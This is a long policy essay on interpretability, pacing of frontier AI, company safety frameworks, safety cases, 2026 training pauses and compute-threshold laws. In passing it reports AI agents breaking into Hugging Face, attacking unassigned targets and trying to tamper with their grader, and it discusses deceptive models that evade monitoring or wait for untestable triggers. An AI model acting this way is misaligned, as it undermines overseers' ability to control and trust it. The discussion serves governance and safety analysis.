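In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

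Interpretability would win the race if it produced something like a brain scan for AI that was very likely to find problems such as a tendency to lie, a drive for power or vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would use it as doctors use MRI, scanning the model, treating any problems with more training, and scanning again to see whether the treatment had worked. As early evidence, Amodei described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

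Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's own forecast was more cautious. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan for even very advanced models within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. On those dates, AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses" would arrive at least three years before the scan.

Amodei suggested that export controls on chips might give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to put interpretability on firmer ground before building the most powerful systems. By his own dates, this would not give interpretability enough time, since even a two-year delay from 2027 would end before 2030. But he thought partial progress was still worthwhile, because each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems.

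He did not want a law requiring companies to scan their models, because the technique was so immature that it wasn't clear what the law should require. He thought governments could at most make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. In 2025, then, he argued for more interpretability research and for a geopolitical lead that would allow time for it, but not for a binding condition on scaling.

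### The case for pacing in 2026

Seventeen months later, Amodei wanted companies to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The damage was small, but the agents attacked targets nobody had told them to and tried to get into the software that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

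He also says he did not support the slowdown that an open letter called for in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He argues that delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time for alignment work.

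The bacteria comparison affects when safety work should happen. Gan's model favoured heavy safety spending early on, but it assumed that lessons from weaker models carry over fully to stronger ones. If Amodei is right about 2023, researchers can't learn some lessons until they have a capable enough model to study. Both views support slowing down when models already show the behaviour that researchers need to explain but are not yet too dangerous to study. Amodei thinks developers have reached that point.

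"Pacing" is a vague word. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" or how to implement it. Lifland and colleagues define it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, which would include compute caps and other rules that require no test of safety or understanding. Amodei's first version was similarly broad. He asked for evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

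*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, is more specific. It lists five principles for legislation, including a condition on scaling. As Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei wants to stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security have improved to match. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can see inside it, but the condition covers safety and security in general, not interpretability specifically.

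The same day, OpenAI came closer to proposing a condition on understanding. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that labs agree on shared limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They think the first threshold should depend on people's continuing ability to monitor the models. Their proposal builds on Pachocki's idea of using perplexity as the common measure. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

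Monitoring is also a weaker requirement than understanding. A company might monitor a model quite well by watching its actions and reading its written reasoning, without being able to explain why it behaves as it does. That could be enough as long as the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning, the assumption Hubinger didn't want safety to depend on.

### What the safety frameworks require

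Most large developers already have conditions of this general kind in their safety frameworks, their published policies on what risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the closest precedent. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level, and in the first version the company promised to pause training if its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards. Dangerous capabilities triggered these measures, and Anthropic was to test its models for them again after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months.

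Anthropic had not yet fully defined the fourth level, but it suggested that developers of models at that level might have to use interpretability to show, from a model's mechanisms, that the model was unlikely to behave in certain catastrophic ways. It described this as an unsolved research problem. In 2025, Amodei still expected formal tests of this sort to be a key part of how Anthropic handled models at that level. If Anthropic had made this a firm requirement, it would have been a scaling condition based on interpretability in the strict sense.

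The version that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 relies more on disclosure. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set out the company's safety goals, and Risk Reports regularly assess the dangers of its models. Anthropic also withdrew its unconditional promise to hold back models when its safeguards weren't ready, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while its competitors carried on. It needed its board's approval for the change but no outsider's consent, so the 2023 promise was a policy that the company could revise when it became hard to keep.

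The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main triggers, also based on capability. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must have such safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. Neither rule requires explaining the model's internals, although interpretability results could presumably help show that a safeguard works.

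In this framework, OpenAI uses a model's capabilities to decide what it considers dangerous, and compute doesn't trigger anything. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with laws such as the EU AI Act, uses legal compute thresholds to determine which laws apply to a model.

A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These precautions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has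 met them.

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its triggers are "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In the first version, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The 2025 versions also address the danger that a model might deceive its developers, relying at first on automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning. They leave safeguards for models that can scheme without showing it in writing to future research. Google can revise the framework on its own, and says that how far it adopts the measures may depend on what other developers do.

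In all three companies' frameworks, capability is the trigger, interpretability is at most a possible source of evidence, and the company can rewrite the condition. A law could fairly easily stop companies from rewriting the condition, but it couldn't supply the missing interpretability science.

### From frameworks to safety cases

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI moved towards a stricter format, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. They shift the burden of proof to the developer, which has to argue that its system is safe and can't simply point to the absence of known problems.

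OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) extends the idea from deployment to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It covers technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

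According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before public release. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These last two containment measures would limit the damage from a model that OpenAI has failed to understand, and they work equally well whatever the reason for its behaviour.

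### The pauses and delays of 2026

Companies had long said they would stop if necessary, and in 2026 some briefly did. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, until smaller runs had provided more evidence of alignment.

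OpenAI confirmed the result on September 1. Astra was the first model it had designated Critical, because with the right tools Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the designation). After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and testing of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman later wrote that this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

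These episodes are decent evidence that a framework can hold back a training run. The August hold is particularly relevant because OpenAI made its largest run wait for more evidence of alignment, not just for a date. But both pauses followed a visible failure, and neither company nor regulator had specified the required evidence in advance. Safety also came to require more compute. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the overhead of monitoring during development at 20%, none of which necessarily goes to interpretability or any other research.

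On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for capabilities research.

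How much time does this buy? The AI Futures Project put the measures into its forecasting model, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports these median delays:

| Measure | Effect on AI progress |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
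| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The six-week delay has little effect in the model, presumably because research continues in the meantime, so the later run starts with better methods and makes up most of the lost time. The 14-day wait applies to every new frontier model and each time keeps the lab from using its best AI for research. Lifland thinks the 2–3 days are slightly too low, and all these estimates are very uncertain. They are still tiny compared with the year that Larsen and Dean expect from a 15% cap on capabilities R&D.

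Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He is talking about the launch of one model, and Lifland about the arrival of dangerous capabilities, so they could both be right. But if Lifland's estimate is roughly correct, the delay has smaller drawbacks as well as smaller benefits, and Anthropic could tolerate a much longer one.

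Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks Amodei has offered to slow to 85. Häggström optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude once AI systems start improving themselves in earnest, so a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days.

Commenters on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the delay was real, since a company that had just finished a round of pretraining might have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. One replied that an employee would probably blow the whistle on a fake delay. The passage announcing the delay gives a date and two aims, but no test that Anthropic must pass before restarting. Outsiders will therefore find it hard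 to tell in January whether the company has met its higher standard or has just decided to stop waiting, though embedded evaluators might be able to tell them.

### No agreed test of understanding

In the same post, Hubinger raised the main technical objection to the 2023 proposal, which is that it is "very unclear" what it would look like to prove that you understand a model. He wanted a test that would work with any method, get stricter as models became more capable, and catch the worst failures, whereas most tests measure average behaviour on a narrow set of examples. He considered several candidates and found a problem with each.

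- *Causal scrubbing.* Researchers state which parts of a model produce a behaviour, then scramble the activity elsewhere and check that the behaviour survives. This shows that the named parts are enough to produce the behaviour, but a lazy developer could name the entire model and pass. A commenter replied that Redwood Research, a safety lab, was experimenting with a version that penalises large explanations and lets an adversary try to show that the parts left out do matter.
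- *Auditing games.* One team plants a flaw and another looks for it, as in the exercise Amodei described. A good result shows that the tools can find planted flaws. It doesn't show that anyone understands a particular model whose flaws, if it has any, nobody planted.
- *Prediction.* The developer forecasts how the model will behave in new situations. It could cheat by training a similar model and watching what it does. And the situation that matters most may be impossible to stage, because a deceptive model could wait for a signal that testers can't fake, such as the solution to a code nobody can break.
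- *Removing data.* The developer fixes a fault only by deleting training data, which would show that it knows what the model learned from what. Taken literally, this means retraining the model every time, at enormous cost.

Hubinger later added a more modest option, in which labs would have to explain each failure after it happened. Being able to say exactly why every past failure occurred would be "a pretty high bar", and perhaps high enough to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI's safety-case guidelines take a step in this direction by including incident investigations. The option depends on progress being slow enough for people to learn from small failures, and on the first really bad failure not being fatal.

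In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) uses the missing test to argue against result-based conditions in general. Westover's premise is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgment, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would probably carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Regulators could also favour one company over another, because a complicated case leaves plenty of room for discretion.

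Westover thinks a rule that stops only dangerous deployments would be risky even with a perfect test, like planning to brake near a cliff without knowing how well the brakes work. Thieves could also steal a nearly dangerous model, or the recipe for it, from a company that had followed the rule and never released it. Westover would start with cruder limits that need no judgment about safety, such as barring AI models less than six months old from AI research or capping the compute for that research, while developing a proper science of risk assessment.

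Parts of this criticism apply more to some proposals than others. Amodei would block training as well as deployment, and OpenAI's guidelines apply to training runs in progress, so both could take effect before a model is finished. Hubinger's condition also starts early, because it requires more understanding with every increase in capability. The argument about unprincipled judgment is harder to answer. It might apply even more strongly to a condition based on interpretability than to a general safety case, which can include evidence from outside the model, such as how well the developer can contain it.

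Supporters can reply that a disputed judgment is better than none. Lifland expects disputes over blocking models to be unavoidable given the current state of the science, but still wants the government to have that power, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products. That seems a good argument for letting a regulator block models, but it doesn't justify relying on the regulator alone while nobody can say what would be a good enough reason to approve one.

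### The developer who stops alone

The competitive pressure that discourages safety spending also discourages a company from waiting for results. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives the example of a careful lab that thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly, but only 60% if somebody else gets there first. By the lab's own estimate, stopping alone would make the world more dangerous, even though it finds a 20% chance of disaster very alarming. On this view, Anthropic's position that everyone should slow down but that it won't stop on its own is quite rational.

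But every lab can make the same calculation and see itself as the careful one. If they all do, none of them stops, and each has a respectable reason for continuing. Anthropic's withdrawal of its 2023 promise and OpenAI's clause about less careful competitors are examples of this reasoning in policy documents.

Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and customers, so other companies copy them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. It is also easier to imagine the mechanism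 working for a practice that is a small burden, such as publishing risk assessments, than for a year's delay.

A better argument for moving first comes from Westover, who thinks a promise to stop later, once things get dangerous, is hard to believe, whereas a company that makes a real sacrifice now shows that it is serious and makes agreement easier. By that standard, even Anthropic's short delay has some value as a signal if outsiders can check it. OpenAI and Anthropic both now ask for shared rules so that cautious labs don't lose out, and a condition that bound all American developers would mostly solve that problem within the United States.

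It would still leave competition from China. In 2025 Amodei hoped for a lead of one or two years to spend on interpretability. By November 2026 he was writing that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, and Westover puts the lead at several months. Westover also says that much Chinese progress comes from following American work closely, so an American slowdown would slow China somewhat too. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any such lead, so he would pause AI research soon and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first. He believes that careful development can make the risks very small.

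## The case for using training compute to decide who must disclose and admit auditors

A share rule requires lawmakers to pick a percentage, and a scaling condition requires them to define a test of safety or understanding that researchers haven't agreed on. A compute threshold avoids both problems because it only determines who must disclose information or admit auditors, and leaves the research to the developer. This is probably a large part of why several governments have passed compute thresholds into law, while share rules and scaling conditions remain company promises and proposals.

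### Compute as a first filter

Before training starts, a developer has to plan the size of the model and its data and reserve the chips, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use and can tell whether a law will apply. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards, since cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. The threshold is also fairly hard to avoid, because a developer that cuts its training compute usually ends up with a worse model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes all these points and adds that a developer using a lot of compute can probably afford to comply.

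A rough calculation shows how much money a company needs to reach a compute threshold. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed does about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour costs $2 (an assumed price), the run costs about $110 million, not counting salaries or failed experiments. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore singles out big companies fairly well by itself, but a threshold of 10^25 needs to be combined with a second test based on money.

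Capabilities are harder to use than training compute for deciding which models a law covers, although they are closer to what lawmakers care about. A developer can measure a model's capabilities only once it exists, and the results depend on who does the testing and how. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a test score decided whether the law applied, a developer would also have a reason to make its model do badly on the test.

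The article concludes that compute should be a first filter, with capability tests among the duties it triggers. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. This power is useful because some dangerous models, particularly in biology, need little compute.

A training-compute threshold covers very few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that a government could assess them itself more quickly and independently than a new industry of private assessors could. A legislature could almost list so few labs by name, but a threshold would also cover any new lab as soon as it trained a large enough model.

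### Disclosure before mandates

A company can truthfully describe how it uses interpretability even if its methods are immature, and it can say so if it used none. Amodei's 2025 objection to requiring interpretability tests, that the technique was too immature for a law to define, therefore doesn't apply to a duty to disclose. He hoped that publicity would reward the more careful companies and encourage a race to the top.

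Disclosure helps because it gives regulators a record of which methods companies find useful, which they would need before they could write a sensible mandate. But a company under no pressure from customers, staff or investors can disclose that it does very little interpretability work and carry on as before.

None of the main laws and proposals contains the specific duty Amodei described. The table compares them. In the last column, "no duty" means the rule doesn't require developers to do interpretability work.

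| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Other conditions | Main duties | Outside audit or access | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | Over 10^26, or over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report training plans, red-teaming results and safety measures to the government | None | No duty |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Over 10^25 | None, and the Commission can designate smaller models | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Not mandatory under the Act; the voluntary Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | No duty |
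| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report incidents | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | No duty |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Optional, with the same disclosure | No duty |
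| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Similar to California's, with stronger protection for whistleblowers | Annual independent audit from 2028 | No duty |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (federal bill) | Over 10^26 | Two higher tiers, set by revenue and AI spending | Transparency and incident reports; in the higher tiers, a safety framework and registration | Annual audit in the middle tier, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier in the top tier | No duty |
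| Anthropic's June 2026 framework (proposal) | Over 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million, or AI R&D spending over $1 billion a year | Publish a safety framework, system cards and six-monthly risk reports; report incidents; run a security programme | An independent evaluator with access to the developer's most capable models | Not mentioned |

US federal policy includes interpretability as something to fund. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends investing in "AI interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs", according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

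Interpretability could still matter under the general duties. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework include among these a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer can only report deception it has noticed, and testing a model from outside is weakest at detecting deception. But the reporting duty doesn't require developers to look for it, and a company with poor tools would have less to report.

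### How the numbers spread

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. The order also called for cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers who trained large models. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule on what developers would have to report. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

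The 10^26 threshold outlasted Biden's order. It was chosen to cover future models: it was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, and no known model had reached it. California's legislature used it in SB 1047, together with a training cost of over $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Lawmakers then used the threshold in SB 53 and in the New York and Illinois laws. By mid-2026, the largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, had used about five times the threshold.

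The EU's lower figure of 10^25 was meant to cover models that existed when the Act passed, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Anthropic's proposal uses the same figure but exempts companies without large revenues or research budgets, so the lower threshold mostly adds more models from the same few companies. In Europe, it can also bring in smaller companies.

The rules also differ slightly in which compute they count. SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same wording. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, which neither American text lists. A model trained mostly on another model's output could therefore have a noticeably larger total under the EU rules than under SB 53.

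### From publishing to auditing

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It is mainly a disclosure law, as is New York's RAISE Act. The first version of the RAISE Act also required outside evaluation, but its sponsors dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills have failed, and that those that became law mostly copied what large companies already did.

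Illinois broke that pattern in 2026 with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. It sets detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and published report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must also keep an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and give monthly updates to those who use it. The law firm Cooley (2026) thinks the law may begin a phase in which regulators expect outside verification as well as disclosure.

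Under Illinois law, an auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements. In practice, much of this means checking whether the developer follows its own safety framework (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarises the provision). These audits are useful because companies have rewritten or qualified their promises before. But a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one, and a company whose framework doesn't mention interpretability could pass the audit every year without anyone examining how its models work.

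In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 plan for federal law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) separates compliance (whether a developer follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework is good enough), and argues that only the government should judge adequacy. The plan would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would work with them continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private auditors could help later, once a healthy market for them exists.

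### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act would put private verifiers in charge of much of that work. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to two committees. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

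Heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI development spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo an annual audit. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, and must hire a licensed verifier to continuously assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

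The middle tier sensibly covers companies with low revenue and high spending. Illinois requires audits only of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would exempt a research company that had taken in $60 million over three years and spent $3 billion on building AI. The FRONTIER Act would require that company to be audited. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, says that using spending keeps the burden on a handful of companies and off smaller innovators.

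The verifier must report at least every six months and may access unredacted records, staff and systems where reasonably necessary for its work. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

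The bill does address adequacy, at least for the largest companies, but its standard is looser than it sounds. A developer's safety measures are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the bill doesn't tell the verifier how to compare the two. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases could accept a very large risk on that basis. Critics in industry worry instead about rules that are too strict. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

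The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Companies in the middle tier would face requirements fairly similar to those Illinois already has. The requirements would be weaker for a frontier developer with less than $1 billion in AI spending over three years but more than $500 million in annual revenue, because the bill would remove the state's audit requirement without adding a federal one.

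### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have made large developers publish a "secure development framework", release documentation with each new model and certify that they were keeping their promises. The threshold would have combined compute with cost, test performance, revenue and R&D, but Anthropic didn't propose a figure for any of them. The state could have fined a company for material violations it didn't fix within 30 days. The framework would not have required outside audits or disclosure of how companies used interpretability, although Amodei had suggested such disclosure earlier that year.

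By June 2026 Anthropic had decided that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the speed of progress as the reason and points to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. Quartz reports that Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which governments regulate because they can kill many people.

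The full proposal in Anthropic (2026) would require developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets, but the company generally couldn't stop it from publishing criticism.

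The public risk report should let a reader follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information would. A company that relied on interpretability to argue that a model was safe would presumably have to explain that evidence well enough for outsiders to judge it. A company could also leave interpretability out and rely on something else.

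Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, so it suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also lists options for blocking dangerous models, without choosing among them. Under one option, an agency could prohibit further releases if the evaluator hadn't had enough time or access to do a proper job. This is close to a scaling condition, because the company could be barred from releasing its next model. But the company could meet the condition by giving the evaluator enough time and access, even if nobody understood the model.

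Anthropic also suggests limiting the agency's power, for example by requiring it to go to court for each remedy, with provisional measures for imminent dangers. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary of Commerce act first and have courts review the action afterwards.

This doesn't really contradict Amodei's position in 2025, because he objected to requiring one immature technique, and an evaluator can use whatever methods work. But the argument for disclosing interpretability work applies at least as well in 2026, and adding it to the risk report would take a sentence. Its absence from both of Anthropic's frameworks is a little surprising, given how heavily the company has promoted the field.

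### Five principles for legislation

The five principles for federal legislation that Amodei set out in November 2026 go further than the June framework:

1. requirements to assess risks
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like an employee's
4. a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors
5. pacing the frontier, so that capabilities don't outrun safety and security.

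The first two largely continue what Anthropic had already proposed. The third adds embedded evaluators, who can see how a company makes decisions from day to day without waiting for a report. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. The last two would restrict development itself. For the speed limit, Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, points out that this is much longer than Anthropic's own 14 days.

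The November essay stays close to the June framework, which opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the framework. Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for negligence. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, strongly agreed on both points.

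### An illustration: three steps at 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP

No law in the table has a series of compute thresholds with heavier duties at each one. The American laws have a single compute threshold and sort the companies above it by revenue. The FRONTIER Act would do the same using revenue and spending. The executive order's second figure, 10^23, applied to a special kind of model and triggered the same reporting. The EU comes closest. The Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings basic documentation duties, and heavier duties start at 10^25. But the lower figure is only guidance, and no further duties start at 10^26 or 10^27.

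Other proposals would make requirements stricter as training compute increases. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which never became law, would have required registration and benchmark tests for models trained with less compute, and a safety plan and a permit for those trained with more.

This invented scheme shows how steps could work for disclosure and access. It applies only to companies that meet the financial test in Anthropic's framework, and each step keeps the duties of the previous one. The costs assume $2 per chip-hour, as above.

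| Training compute | Approximate cost of the run | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 FLOP | $11 million | Publish a safety framework, test results and a statement of how interpretability was used, if at all |
| Over 10^26 FLOP | $110 million | Annual outside audit, with unredacted documents and black-box access to the model |
| Over 10^27 FLOP | $1.1 billion | White-box access for the auditor before release, and an embedded evaluator during training |

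A hypothetical company trains three models in turn. The first is the model from the earlier 6ND calculation, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The company has to publish three documents. In its statement on interpretability, it might report that it trained a few probes to detect deception and found nothing, or that it did no interpretability work.

The second model has a trillion active parameters and is trained on 35 trillion tokens, which takes 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. This time, an auditor compares the company's statement with its internal records. If the probes had in fact given worrying results on some tests, the auditor could find out and say so. The auditor still can't independently examine the model's internal activity.

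For its third model, the company plans two trillion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens, or 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. It knows before training that it will cross the top threshold, so it has time to arrange for an evaluator to join the team and for the auditor to work safely with the weights. Determining what the auditor would need to do this well is a separate and difficult problem. The law never sets how much interpretability research the company must do, but by the third model someone outside the company can do some.

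Training after pretraining complicates the scheme. If the company had planned a smaller third model, with 8 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, it would have expected to stay on the second step. Another 3 × 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning would take the total to 1.1 × 10^27, past the next threshold. The law would have to specify whether the company must stop and admit the evaluator when it crosses the threshold or may finish training first. Requiring companies to give notice at, say, 80% of a threshold would avoid most surprises.

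A regulator might also want strong duties to start early. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. A regulator worried about abilities it expects at 10^27 FLOP could apply a tenfold safety margin by requiring white-box access from 10^26 FLOP.

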